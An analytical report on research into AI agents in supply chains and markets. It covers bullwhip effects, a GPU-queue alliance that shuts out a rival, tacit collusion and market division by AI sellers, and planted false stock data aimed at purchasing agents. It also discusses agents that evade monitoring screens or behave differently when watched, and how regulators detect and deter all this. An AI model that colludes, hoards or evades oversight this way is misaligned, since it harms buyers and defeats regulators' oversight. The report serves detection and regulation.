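The researchers compared the models' results with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students. They report that, without any adjustments, Qwen-3 4B's costs were 77 percent lower than the student teams' and GPT-5 mini's were 33 percent lower. With data sharing, spending limits and better prompts, the best saving was 80 percent. These figures are approximate, because the student average works out to about 6,900 from the first percentage and 5,900 from the second. GPT-5 mini's worst run cost more than either average, although the students' worst games may have cost even more.

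Long and colleagues call the growth of these differences between runs the "agent bullwhip". In the Qwen runs, the retailer's orders in a given week were almost the same every time, but the distributor's and the factory's varied widely. The spread also grew over time. An unusual order in an early week changes a firm's stock and debts, which changes its later orders.

The researchers tried to steady the agents by asking the model for each order 10 or 100 times and taking the most common answer. This did not help because voting removes only random errors, and in most of its answers the model overreacted to unfilled orders and overlooked goods already on the way. A spending limit worked better because it blocked the most excessive orders, whatever the reasoning behind them. It cut costs by 25 percent for GPT-5 mini and 41 percent for Llama. The most effective remedy was further training that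 rewarded the model for lowering the whole chain's cost.

The studies found different effects from sharing information. Jiang and colleagues found that orders varied less in every team when agents could see one another's stock and unfilled orders. Long and colleagues found that sharing data on stock and goods in transit helped little and often made the bullwhip effect worse. Telling every agent what customers were buying, however, cut costs by 7 to 38 percent. The two studies used different models and different versions of the game. Jiang's agents knew the range of customer demand from the start, so they had less to learn from sales figures. A firm would have to test its own agents before choosing what to share.

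### A full warehouse and an empty shop

Vendor-managed inventory is a common remedy for the bullwhip effect. One firm handles ordering for the whole chain, so orders no longer depend on several rounds of guesses. *The Collaboration Paradox* (Dhar, 2025) simulated this for 150 days with a supplier, a manufacturer and a retailer that sold about 10 units a day. On day 60, one of four disruptions began, such as a transport delay or a 50 percent surge in demand.

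In the baseline, which used no AI, every firm ordered up to a fixed stock level, and the chain met only 11 to 12 percent of customer demand. An AI manufacturer pursuing its own interest did no better in three of the four disruptions. Early versions of the cooperative system, which was meant to fix this, often met less than 5 percent of demand. The manufacturer placed one large order for everyone and kept all the goods in its own warehouse. The retailer's shelves stayed empty because it had stopped ordering, which was now the manufacturer's job.

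The goods stayed with the manufacturer because the program contained no step for sending them on. Dhar calls this hoarding, but the manufacturer had not decided to keep them. In his introduction, Dhar denies that the failure was an implementation error, but in his discussion he attributes it to the "implemented operational protocol" and not to the AI's intent. The explanation in the discussion fits the description of the program. Parts of the AI's role were also scripted. In the main strategy experiment, an ordinary Python function replaced the language model's written answer, and fixed rules replaced an expert panel.

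The baseline is also a weak standard. Meeting all demand in the 59 days before the disruption would alone have given a service level of about 39 percent, so a chain that reached 12 percent was already failing to meet demand before the disruption. Once Dhar added a rule that moved stock to the retailer, the cooperative system met all demand during a transport disruption, in one run for each of three strategies.

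The experiment is therefore poor evidence that AI agents tend to hoard, but it illustrates how dividing duties can create artificial scarcity. A buyer would find nothing on the shelf, even though the manufacturer's agent could report that it had ordered and received enough goods and the retailer's agent could report that it had followed the rules.

### An alliance over cheap computing time

In the Beer Game, agents that take too much do so by mistake. Huang and colleagues gave agents a scarce resource and a way to help one another get it. Agents A, B and C queued for a single graphics processor (GPU), each with a job made up of a six-hour stage and then a four-hour stage. The first 20 hours cost $30 each, and later hours cost $150 each. Every agent started with $180, exactly enough to run the first stage at the lower price, and earned $500 for completing that stage. An agent that had just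 finished a stage could use a "guarantee" to move one other agent to the front of the queue, and then went to the back itself.

The initial order was A, B, C. The table follows from these rules and the patterns Huang and colleagues describe. The number after each letter is the stage.

| Arrangement | Stages run in cheap hours | Cheap hours used | Agents that finish both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
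| No guarantees | A1, B1, C1 | 18 | None |
| Free guarantees | A1, C1, A2, C2 | 20 | A and C |
| $80 per guarantee | A1, C1, A2 | 16 | A |

In four of six trials, A used its guarantee to put C ahead of B. It never chose B, which was already next in line. In some logs A wrote that it was "creating an ally", and in others that the change would unsettle its competitors without hurting A. C usually returned the favour. When guarantees were free, A and C tended to use up the cheap hours between them, and B never ran.

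The most interesting result is that the agents found this strategy without being told to form an alliance, though the rules largely led them to it. The agents were told to pursue their own profit. The second stage cost $600 at the higher price, and an agent that had spent its $180 had only $500 left. Each job therefore needed 10 hours at the lower price, and at most two of the three agents could finish under any schedule. Without guarantees, none could finish. The alliance excluded B, but it raised the number of finished jobs from zero to two.

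The $80 fee weakened the alliance, because A had no reason to pay for a second favour once its own job was done. Huang and colleagues report fewer monopolisation failures with the fee. They count a failure only if some agents use up the entire cheap period and leave another unable to finish. With the fee, four cheap hours remained, so this did not count as a failure. But B, which the alliance had shut out, was no better off, because its first stage needed six hours and would have cost $900 at the higher price.

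Six trials are also too few to estimate how often such alliances form, and the reported counts are inconsistent. A helped C in four trials, but C reportedly repaid A in four and helped B in two.

### False stock reports and goods held without buying

Someone who wants a shortage can exploit the reactions that cause accidental ones. Suppose a supplier has 150 units, enough for two buyers who need 60 each. The attacker spreads a false report that only 100 units are left. One buyer believes it and orders 120, while the other still orders 60. Orders now total 180, so the supplier rations its stock between the buyers in proportion to their orders, giving the first 100 units and the second 50. The second buyer is 10 units short and the first has 40 more than it needs, but the supplier's accurate records show only that its stock ran out.

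The false report could come from the supplier, a rival with stock to sell, a trader who has bet on higher prices, or anyone able to alter the data that purchasing agents read. A lie near the customer may do more damage than one near the factory. In the first example, a false sales figure that added 5 cases to the retailer's demand would have made the factory produce 80 extra, just as real demand did. An attacker might therefore need to tamper with only one retailer's agent.

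The IBM case and the store data support the first half of this mechanism, that human buyers stock up when they expect a shortage. The Beer Game studies don't test whether purchasing agents would react the same way to a planted report, because their agents receive accurate figures and no two buyers compete for the same stock. Huang and colleagues studied misreporting by agents with private information, but in a cooperative task where later agents acted on an altered report, not in a market for goods.

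Bots can also take goods off sale without buying them, an attack known as denial of inventory. Many online shops reserve an item for a short time once a customer puts it in the basket. If a shop has 100 units and holds each for 15 minutes, a program can keep them all reserved with 9,600 requests a day, or 96 per unit. Other customers see the product as sold out until the bots stop and the last holds expire.

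The attack can affect companies further up the chain if the shop's purchasing agent treats reserved units as sold. The agent would mistake the reservations for a surge in demand and order more, passing a false signal to the wholesaler. Once the reservations lapsed, the shop would have its original 100 units and a delivery it did not need. Simple scripts can already do this without a language model. An AI agent might make the attack harder to stop by varying its behaviour to look like an undecided shopper, but this is speculation.

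### From accidents to colluding suppliers

Suppliers might first profit from a shortage they did not plan. In the earlier Cournot example, a breakdown that cut each firm's output from 40 units to 30 would raise its profit from 1,600 to 1,800. An agent judged by profit would therefore score better during the breakdown. It might then be slow to restore output, and if its rival did the same, the accidental shortage would become tacit collusion.

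Simulations support parts of this path. In them, language models cause swings in supply by accident, some AI sellers keep prices high without being told to collude, and agents form alliances over a scarce resource when the rules reward it. Tran and Yu's trading programs, which learned to hold back without punishing one another, come closest to the step in between.

It is still conjecture that suppliers' agents would learn to prolong a shortage, or to cause the next one with false stock reports. The Beer Game cannot test this, because prices never change and every firm pays for the orders it fails to fill, so no agent can gain from a shortage. The pricing simulations cannot test it either, because their sellers can profit from high prices but hold no stock and face no delays. A test would need rival suppliers that hold stock, report it to buyers, and earn more when the buyers believe it is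 running out.

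## Detecting and deterring harmful coordination

Sellers that hold back goods leave traces in prices, quantities and market shares, even if they never exchange messages. A regulator or marketplace operator can search these records for suspicious patterns, test how sellers respond when one of them starts to compete, and make withholding less profitable. Defences for voting groups help little here because they rely on most members being honest. An auditor also cannot calculate regret as in a cooperative group, because rival sellers have no common goal to measure it against.

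### Suspicious patterns and their innocent causes

A screen is a statistic that investigators calculate from market data to decide where to look more closely. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) measures concentration by adding the squares of the sellers' market shares. If two sellers split a market equally, the HHI is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and if one of them makes every sale, it is 1.

Investigators can measure a firm's specialisation with the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation of the firm's output across its products divided by the average. A firm that makes 50 units of each of two products has a CV of 0. If it makes 100 units of one and none of the other, its CV is 1.

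Other screens track patterns over time, such as several sellers cutting output in the same week, or prices that hardly vary although costs do. A cartel has a reason to keep prices stable, since its members could mistake any change for cheating. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran an experiment with AI sellers, using an automatic monitor that screened for concentration, specialisation, parallel moves and low variance. All four patterns can also have innocent causes.

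| Pattern | Possible innocent cause | What an investigator could check |
|---|---|---|
| One seller dominates a product | It makes the product more cheaply | Production costs |
| Each seller specialises | Their costs differ | Whether they specialise more than the costs explain |
| Sellers move together | A shared cost has changed, or their agents run on the same model | Invoices, and how each agent reacts to the same news alone |
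| Prices hardly vary | Costs are steady, or long contracts fix the price | Whether prices stay the same when costs change |

AI sellers make the third pattern especially hard to interpret. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) point out in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* that shared training data and similar designs can make independent agents look coordinated. In a new kind of market, investigators may also have no record of competitive behaviour to use for comparison. Agents that learn which patterns attract penalties could add random variation to their prices or take turns winning sales.

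### Withheld electricity in Italy

Screens are easier to evaluate when investigators know when a cartel was active. *Machine Learning for Detecting Collusion and Capacity Withholding in Wholesale Electricity Markets* (Proz and Huber, 2025) studies two such cases in Italy. In both, producers withheld electricity from the day-ahead market, which sets a single price for each hour of the next day. The grid operator, Terna, then had to start up their plants through the balancing market, which covers last-minute needs and pays each seller its own asking price.

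The first case took place in Campania, in southern Italy, in 2010. On Sundays and public holidays from May to October, four generating units with three owners were the only ones running in a local cluster. The owners asked such high prices in the day-ahead market that nobody bought their power. They knew that the grid operator, Terna, would then need at least one of the units, and they took turns providing one. The average balancing price was about two and a half times the day-ahead price. The market operator did not suspect a cartel at first, because balancing power normally costs more. An anonymous tip led to the investigation that uncovered the owners' secret communications.

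The second case, in Brindisi in 2016, involved four units with two owners. The larger owner began withholding power alone, and the other later joined in. Investigators found no explicit communication, so the authorities examined each company's conduct separately instead of charging them with collusion. Terna's balancing costs were €320 million higher than in the previous year.

Proz and Huber calculated 12 established screens from the offers to start up plants in the balancing market, including the variance of the offers and the gap between the two lowest. They added four new screens for the day-ahead market: the number of offers, the quantity offered, the number of offers accepted, and the quantity accepted. Physical withholding lowers the first two, and economic withholding lowers the last two because the producer still makes an offer but nobody accepts it.

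The researchers then trained a combination of five machine-learning methods to label each hourly auction as collusive or competitive. They used three-quarters of the auctions for training and the rest for testing, and repeated this ten times with different random splits. The table shows the percentage of test auctions labelled correctly.

| Sellers in the balancing data | Balancing screens | Day-ahead screens | Both |
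|---|---|---|---|
| Campania, cartel members only | 61 | 70 | 79 |
| Brindisi, cartel members only | 90 | 92 | 96 |
| Campania, all sellers in the zone | 99.9 | 84 | 99.8 |
| Brindisi, all sellers in the zone | 98 | 89 | 98 |

The new screens helped when the balancing data covered only the cartel members but added nothing when the data covered every seller. The first row is very uncertain because it is based on 37 auctions, about nine in each test.

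The high figures in the last two rows may overstate how well the method recognises collusion. All the competitive auctions took place after the cartels had ended, so the program could have learned to recognise the time of year or the plants then running. Neighbouring hours of the same day could also appear in both the training and the test data. In the Campania data for all sellers, a single statistic, which measures how extreme the outlying offers are, separated the two periods almost perfectly. Proz and Huber warn that their method may fit these two cases too closely. Training it on one case and testing it on the other would have been harder, and closer to what a regulator needs.

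The researchers also balanced their samples so that half the auctions were collusive, but collusion is presumably much rarer in practice. If 100 of 10,000 auctions were collusive and a program labeled 98 percent of each kind correctly, it would catch 98 of the collusive auctions but also flag 198 of the 9,900 competitive ones, so about two out of three alarms would be false. That may be acceptable if an alarm only leads to a closer look, but not if it leads straight to a fine.

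### Making one seller compete

A more direct test is to make one seller cut its price or raise its output and see whether the others punish it. Investigators can rarely do this with human cartels, but with access to the sellers' software they could run the test in a copy of the market, as Tran and Yu did with simulated sellers.

Where sellers set prices, a response counts as punishment only if it is stronger than ordinary competition would produce. A later return to the old prices is further evidence of a cartel.

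Where sellers set quantities, the direction of a rival's response helps show whether it is competing or enforcing a cartel. In the earlier Cournot example, a competing firm B makes 40 units. If the investigator raises A's output from 40 to 50, B's most profitable reply is to cut its output to 35. In a cartel, B makes 30 units. If B enforces the cartel, it will respond to an increase in A's output from 30 to 45 by raising its own to 40 or more. If B stays at 30, it is not punishing A, and the high price probably has another cause, such as programs that have stopped experimenting.

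Without a copy, the investigator would have to run the test in the live market, at the expense of the seller that competes. Demand might change during the test, so one trial would prove little. The agents might also behave differently if they recognised the test. Reid and colleagues suggest checking for this by changing only what an agent's instructions tell it about monitoring. An agent that competes only when told that it is being watched cannot be trusted to behave naturally in an audit. Lee and Park (2026) concluded in *Faithful yet Collusive*, from experiments with nine language models, that reading agents' written reasoning is not enough on its own to detect collusion, so it cannot replace such tests.

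### Fines for dividing a market

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested whether monitoring and fines could stop AI sellers from dividing products between them. In their market, two firms each make two products. Each firm can make one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50, and its rival's costs are reversed. The researchers tested all six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, including three that matched a model with a copy of itself. They ran each pairing 15 times under each of three sets of rules, for 90 runs per set.

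Under the first set, the firms' only rule was to maximise profit. Under the second, their prompts included a ban on coordinating output, dividing products or restricting supply, and a warning that somebody might be monitoring them. The third set replaced the written ban with enforcement.

An ordinary program, not a language model, calculated the four screens from the market record. A firm that showed signs of collusion first received a warning, then fines of 35, 75 and finally 100 percent of its profit in the round, with a minimum of $200. As a last resort, the program could shut the firm out of the market for a period such as five rounds. Two rounds of acceptable behaviour earned a firm a credit that lowered its fine by one step. Before each decision, the firm received a notice of its status, what it had paid and how to recover, including advice to spread its output across both products.

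The researchers gave each run a collusion tier from 0 to 4, depending on how far concentration and specialisation exceeded their levels at the Nash equilibrium. A run counted as severe, or tier 4, if specialisation was more than 150 percent above its equilibrium level, if concentration was more than 80 percent above its own, or if both were high enough together.

| | No rules | Written ban | Monitoring and fines |
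|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs at tier 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs at tier 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit per run | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

Enforcement produced a lower average tier than either alternative in all six pairings. If enforcement had made no difference, the chance of all six moving in the same direction would be one in 32. The written ban had mixed effects, lowering the average tier from 3.20 to 2.40 for two copies of Grok-4 Fast but raising it from 2.93 to 3.60 for two copies of GPT-5 Mini.

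The researchers explain the effect of fines with a simple condition. Collusion stops paying when

probability of a penalty × size of the penalty ≥ gain from collusion

Under the demand and costs reported for Lin and colleagues' original experiment, each firm earns $1,444 a round at the Nash equilibrium and $1,800 if each makes only its cheaper product, a gain of $356. A fine of 35 percent of the $1,800 would be $630, which would remove the expected gain if the chance of being fined was at least about 56 percent. The chance would need to be only about 26 percent with a 75 percent fine, and 20 percent with a 100 percent fine.

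However, a fine set as a share of profit does not change which output earns the most in that round. A firm that keeps 65 percent of its profit still does best by maximizing it, and a firm that loses all its profit has no reason to prefer one output to another. The incentive to change comes from avoiding future fines, so the firm has to know what will end them. The notices supplied this information, and the experiment cannot separate their effect from that of the fines. A fourth set of rules, with notices but no fines, would have separated the two.

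Firms also did not simply learn the rules and obey them. The program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and acted in 81 of the 90 runs. It is unclear how many of these penalties were false alarms, because the experiment had no group of firms known to be competing.

### Whether buyers gained

A more serious weakness is that the same measures, concentration and specialisation, triggered the fines and determined the collusion tier. A firm could therefore improve its score by spreading its output across both products, as the notices advised, which would not necessarily lower prices. The paper reports the firms' profits but not prices, total output or buyers' surplus.

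In the original experiment, the price of each product is 100 minus half its total output. The rows below, calculated from this formula, show how far the tier can differ from the harm to buyers. In each row, the two firms mirror each other.

| Output per firm, cheaper and costlier product | Price | Profit per firm | Buyers' surplus, per product | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46.7 and 26.7 (Nash equilibrium) | 63.3 | 1,444 | 1,344 | 0 |
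| 60 and 0 | 70.0 | 1,800 | 900 | 4 |
| 80 and 5 | 57.5 | 1,438 | 1,806 | 4 |
| 50 and 35 | 57.5 | 1,138 | 1,806 | 0 |
| 35 and 20 | 72.5 | 1,588 | 756 | 0 |

In the second row, the firms divide the market completely, and buyers lose. But Lin and colleagues found that their firms often settled close to the third row, with about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. This counts as severe collusion, although the price is lower and the firms earn slightly less than at the Nash equilibrium.

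If firms in that position spread their output evenly enough to reach the fourth row, the tier drops from 4 to 0 while buyers gain nothing. Each firm makes 30 more units of the product that costs it an extra $10, so its profit falls by 21 percent. The last row is worse for buyers than complete division, but it also scores 0 because the firms restrict both products in proportion. The monitor might detect it if both firms cut output sharply in the same round, but it could easily miss a gradual reduction.

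The reported profits do not show which of these changes took place. Average profit was 16 percent lower with enforcement than without any rules, which could be due to lower prices or a move to costlier production. The researchers also attribute part of the fall to the fines. One published notice lists a fine of $1,442. If all 427 fines were that large, they would average about $6,800 a run, or roughly half the fall in profit.

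The firms may not have overcharged even when they had no rules. The paper's measure of excess profit compares the profit from a whole run with the Nash profit from a single round, which makes the excess look enormous. The two firms would together earn $2,889 a round at the Nash equilibrium, so their average profit without rules equaled 27.6 rounds of Nash profit. The paper does not state how long a run lasted, but one notice dates from round 25. If runs ended there, the firms earned about 11 percent more than the Nash profit, but if runs lasted 28 rounds or more, they earned less. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that enforcement lowers prices, though it is good evidence that enforcement changes how AI sellers divide products.

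### Warnings, damages and a new competitor

Garra tried three ways of lowering prices in his DeepSeek-V3.1 markets and measured the prices directly. He did seven runs for each combination of prompt and remedy. As before, the first prompt stressed profitability and the second encouraged exploration. The table gives average prices in the last 50 rounds.

| Remedy | First prompt | Second prompt | Nash price |
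|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.40 | 1.47 |
| Warning in the prompt | 1.58 | 1.45 | 1.47 |
| Deduction for expected damages | 1.51 | 1.43 | 1.47 |
| Third seller with random prices | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.39 |

The warning stated that an antitrust regulator was monitoring the market and might impose penalties. Under the first prompt, the warning lowered prices, but six of the seven runs still ended above the Nash level, compared with three when Garra used the deduction.

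The deduction imitates the damages that a cartel might have to pay to its customers. In each round, a firm's overcharge is the amount by which its price exceeds the Nash price, multiplied by the units it sells. The program keeps 90 percent of the firm's previous damages balance and adds 15 percent of the new overcharge. It then multiplies this balance by a probability of detection and subtracts the result from the firm's profit. The probability starts at 2 percent and rises when prices stay high over 25 rounds or increase suddenly.

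If both firms held the monopoly price, the probability would reach 66 percent. Each firm's profit would fall from about 34 a round to 17, below the 22 it would earn at the Nash equilibrium. But two firms charging about 1.65 would still keep about 27 each. The formula therefore discourages extreme prices but leaves a milder cartel profitable, though most of the AI sellers did not find it.

This penalty targets the harm to buyers more directly than a fine on all profit, and it is zero for a firm at or below the Nash price. The agents did not know the formula and only saw their profits shrink. Garra found no clear sign in their notes that they had recognised the formula. A real regulator would find the penalty harder to apply, because calculating the Nash price requires knowing every seller's costs and how buyers respond to prices.

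The new seller had the largest effect, though it did not try to undercut the others and chose a random price between 1.43 and 1.52 in each round. An extra competitor would normally lower prices somewhat. The Nash price for the other two sellers falls by 0.08, but their actual price fell by 0.40 under the first prompt. Random prices may have made it harder for the two agents to follow each other, but the experiment cannot separate this from the ordinary effect of competition.

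Entry has also broken up coordination among human firms. Idowu and colleagues describe the French mobile phone market, in which three operators avoided offering cheap plans until a fourth, Free Mobile, entered in 2012. The three then launched low-cost brands. Garra's third seller never runs out of goods, but a newcomer to a market with an artificial shortage would need its own stock or factory to break up coordination.

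Seven runs per combination are too few for precise estimates, and the main statistical tests compare the two prompts, not each remedy with the baseline. Neither Garra nor Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues forced a seller to compete after applying a remedy, so it is unclear whether the agents would still have punished a price cut or whether high prices would return once enforcement stopped.

### Rewarding the first seller to break away

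Competition authorities also try to make cartel members distrust one another by running leniency programmes, under which the first member to confess escapes punishment. Idowu and colleagues cite the European truck cartel, in which the manufacturer MAN revealed the arrangement and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. The other members' fines totalled €2.93 billion.

An AI seller that has drifted into tacit collusion may have nothing to confess. Idowu and colleagues therefore describe a scheme by Banerjee that rewards price cuts instead of confessions. The marketplace guarantees the revenue of the first seller to cut its price, but pays only if the others retaliate. If the guarantee works, sellers no longer fear retaliation, competition returns, and the marketplace pays nothing.

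In the Cournot example, a firm that cheats earns 2,025 in the first round and 1,600 in each later round, compared with 1,800 a round if it keeps to the restriction. A payment of 200 a round throughout the retaliation would make cheating profitable however patient the firms are. But at a δ of 0.98, a firm facing permanent retaliation would gain from cheating only if the payments lasted at least 187 rounds.

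The marketplace would also have trouble recognising retaliation. If B raises its output to 40 after A has cheated, it may be punishing A or it may have started to compete, which the marketplace wants. Sellers could also collude and then take turns breaking away to collect the payments. And a guarantee has no effect on programs that keep prices high because they have stopped trying lower ones.

Another option is to reward agents for reporting suspicious behaviour by others. Idowu and colleagues suggest separate observer agents that do not trade, as well as rewards for sellers that report their rivals. Rewarding sellers gives them an obvious motive to accuse competitors falsely, so somebody would have to verify each report. This may be difficult if the evidence is another model's opinion about a pattern of prices.

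Changes to the market avoid some of these problems. In a sealed-bid auction, sellers each submit a single secret offer, so one of them can undercut the cartel and win before the others find out. A marketplace can also limit messages to what a transaction needs, or regularly change which sellers meet. Idowu and colleagues also recommend using different models, although the experiments with mixed AI sellers show that this does not reliably lower prices. They did not test their proposals.

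Penalties, like votes, have to be tied to a registered company or something equally lasting. Otherwise, a firm could replace a penalised agent with a slightly altered copy under a new name.

### Quotas, prices and automatic pauses

Reid and colleagues discuss controls for agents that overuse a shared resource, such as a reservoir or a budget for computing services. The platform can set quotas, ration the resource or charge for each use. When total use passes a threshold, a circuit breaker can automatically slow the agents or pause the system. The researchers want these thresholds kept secret so that agents cannot stay just below them.

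Quotas can also limit hoarding. In the earlier example of a false stock report, one of two buyers ordered twice the 60 units it needed and left the other 10 short. If the supplier had limited each buyer to 75 of its 150 units, the first would have received 75 and the second its full 60. The limit would fail if the first buyer could register a second agent, and it would leave a buyer that needed 90 units 15 short.

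A charge works better against bots that reserve goods without buying them. In the earlier example, the bots needed 9,600 reservations a day to keep 100 units off sale. A charge of 10 cents per reservation, refunded on purchase, would cost the attacker $960 a day and a genuine customer nothing.

However, a quota on sellers can help a cartel. In the Cournot example, limiting each firm to 30 units would produce exactly the shortage the firms wanted. A requirement to offer goods makes more sense, but it also needs a price limit. In Italy, all suitable power plants had to take part in the balancing market, and the producers still made money there because they could set their own prices.

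Reid and colleagues also propose that platforms monitor all participants for synchronised price moves, bids that support one another and matching changes in supply. Such signals could trigger a pause or the suspension of the sellers involved. Suspension is a risky remedy for a shortage. If a regulator removed firm A from the Cournot market, firm B would be a monopoly. It would make 60 units and charge 70, the same output and price as under the cartel.

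### Records that auditors and colluders can both use

To detect withholding or justify a fine, an auditor needs detailed records. The enforcement program used by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues keeps a log that it can add to but not change. Each entry identifies the version of the public rules that applied, so a firm or an outside auditor can check whether a fine followed them. Publishing the rules also tells firms how to comply, but it may help them find ways to harm buyers without triggering a penalty. Secret thresholds make this harder, but they also make it harder for an accused firm to contest a decision.

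Public records can also help colluders watch one another, as the Agri Stats reports could. In the governed Cournot experiment, each firm's notice also listed its rival's status. Suppose two firms have secretly divided the market and cannot see each other's output. If A learns that the monitor has cleared B of specialising, it may infer that B has started to sell A's product. The firms in the experiment probably learned little from the notices, because they could already see detailed market results.

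Idowu and colleagues recount that container shipping companies had publicly announced future price increases, which let each company see what the others intended. In 2016, the European Commission had the companies stop publishing non-binding price intentions but did not fine them.

Publishing only old totals has the same limits here as in the Agri Stats settlement, especially when the sellers are few or patient. A regulator could receive each seller's records promptly while competitors see only the old totals, but buyers who need current stock figures for planning would not get them.

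Reid and colleagues suggest a technique that could give buyers some of this information. Cryptographic methods let an agent prove a claim, such as having enough money for a purchase, without revealing its balance. A supplier could similarly prove that it has enough stock to fill an order without showing its rivals how much it holds. This protects buyers from a supplier that promises more than it has, but it doesn't expose one that is withholding goods, which can truthfully prove that it holds at least the amount it has declared. An auditor would still have to inspect the warehouse to find out whether there is more.

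## Who is responsible when no one intended the outcome

Even if an audit proves that five suppliers held back goods, it may not settle who is responsible for the shortage. A firm is causally responsible if its conduct helped bring the shortage about, legally responsible if a court or regulator can make it pay, and morally responsible if it deserves blame. A firm can be responsible in one of these ways but not the others. A supplier whose factory burned down may have helped cause a shortage without deserving blame, and an employer may have to pay for an employee's mistake even if it didn't know about the mistake.

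### How much each supplier contributed

Suppose a shortage occurs if at least three of five suppliers withhold their goods. A common test for a cause is to ask whether the harm would have happened without it. If exactly three suppliers withhold, each counts as a cause, because the shortage would not have happened if any one of them had sold normally. But if all five withhold, no supplier counts as a cause under this test, because the other four would have caused the shortage anyway.

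Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* avoids this result by counting the fewest other suppliers that would have to change their conduct before the one in question became decisive. If that number is *k*, the supplier's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1). When all five withhold, supplier A becomes decisive once two of the others sell normally, so *k* is 2 and A's degree is 1/3. Each of the other four also has a degree of 1/3.

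The Shapley value gives a different result. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) explains that it was originally meant to divide the gains from joint work fairly in economics. If the suppliers start to withhold one at a time, in a random order, the shortage begins with the third, so that supplier is assigned the whole harm for that order. Each of the five suppliers comes third in 24 of the 120 possible orders, so each is assigned 1/5 of the harm overall.

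| Suppliers withholding | Is each one decisive? | Degree of responsibility, each | Sum of the degrees | Shapley share, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | 1 | 3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | No | 1/2 | 2 | 1/4 |
| 5 | No | 1/3 | 5/3 | 1/5 |

The degrees of responsibility do not add up to one, so they cannot serve as each supplier's share of the loss. If the shortage cost buyers $3 million and each supplier paid that sum multiplied by its degree, five suppliers would pay $5 million in total and three would pay $9 million. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) points out that the degree does not behave like a probability, although it always lies between 0 and 1.

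A party's degree of responsibility also falls as more parties join in. In Chockler and Halpern's election example, each of the winner's voters has a degree of 1 after a 6–5 victory, 1/6 after 11–0 and 1/501 after 1001–0. A decisive supplier could therefore cut its degree from 1 to 1/3 by persuading two rivals to withhold supply as well, although this would make the shortage harder to end.

The degree of responsibility can also miss differences in firm size. Suppose A withholds 20,000 units, B, C and D withhold 10,000 each, and a shortage occurs once 30,000 units are missing. Each supplier would become decisive if one other sold normally, so all four have a degree of 1/2. The Shapley value assigns A half of the responsibility for the harm and the others a sixth each, which reflects A's larger part in the shortage.

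The Shapley value always divides the whole harm, but it averages over hypothetical orders in which the firms could have begun to withhold. If records show that D began to withhold a week after the shortage started, D did not start it, yet the standard calculation still assigns D a sixth of the harm. The shares also may not reflect how much power each firm had. When exactly three of the five suppliers withhold, the calculation assigns each of the three a third of the harm, although any one of them could have prevented all of it.

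Both results depend on how the investigator describes the events. Chockler and Halpern imagine two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw stones at a bottle. Suzy's stone arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. If the description covers only who threw, both children are causes, each with a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If it also covers which stone hit the bottle, Billy's degree falls to zero. Similarly, in a shortage, a log of orders without delivery times could make a bystander look like a cause.

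Neither calculation depends on why a supplier held back. A firm with a broken machine would get the same score as one trying to raise prices. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a separate degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility a party could expect to have, given what it believed before it acted. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

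Suppose supplier A thinks it equally likely that none, one, two, three or four of its rivals will withhold. If A withholds too, its degree of responsibility in those five cases is 0, 0, 1, 1/2 and 1/3 respectively, and its degree of blame is the average, about 0.37. If A had been certain that all its rivals would sell normally, its degree of blame would have been zero, even if a shortage followed.

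If blame depended only on what a party actually believed, ignorance would be a complete excuse, so a court may ask what the party should have known. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for patients with high blood pressure. The doctor is blameless given her actual beliefs, but not if she should have read the literature and checked the patient's blood pressure. The same question arises for a firm that never looked at how its purchasing or pricing agent behaved. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives a party had, though both matter to moral responsibility.

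Responsibility can also be assigned before anything has happened. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) includes a forward-looking measure based on every way a situation could develop, and uses the Shapley value to compare the participants. Five identical suppliers would presumably receive equal shares of responsibility, since any three of them could cause a shortage. The measure could help a marketplace decide who must keep records or hold reserves, but it would be an unfair basis for fines because it assigns responsibility even to suppliers that never withhold anything.

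### Finding the agent at fault

These calculations start from a known list of who did what. An investigator usually has to reconstruct that list from logs, which can run to more than a hundred steps. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could do this. The study used logs of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems that had tried to answer practical questions, often by searching the web.

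For each failure, three experts named the agent responsible and the step at which it made its decisive error. An error is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. If a log contained several decisive errors, only the earliest counted. The experts spent about 84 hours on this in total, and each was unsure of 15 to 30 percent of their own judgements.

The researchers then gave the logs to a language model, mainly GPT-4o. The model either read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the mistake. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over two kinds of system and over tests with and without the correct answer to the original question.

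| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5 | 8.7 |
| One step at a time | 32.1 | 14.2 |
| Repeated halving | 40.5 | 13.6 |
| Random guess | 20.6 | 11.6 |

The best method for identifying the responsible agent was wrong almost half the time. The best method for finding the step where the error occurred was barely better than guessing, and accuracy was close to zero in the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps. Newer models may do better, but the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 did not consistently beat GPT-4o.

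The methods were more useful for spotting patterns. Across all the logs from one carefully designed system, each method identified the same agent as the human experts did as the one most often at fault. An engineer could use this result to decide which agent to improve first, but it would be poor evidence in a dispute over who should pay for a single shortage.

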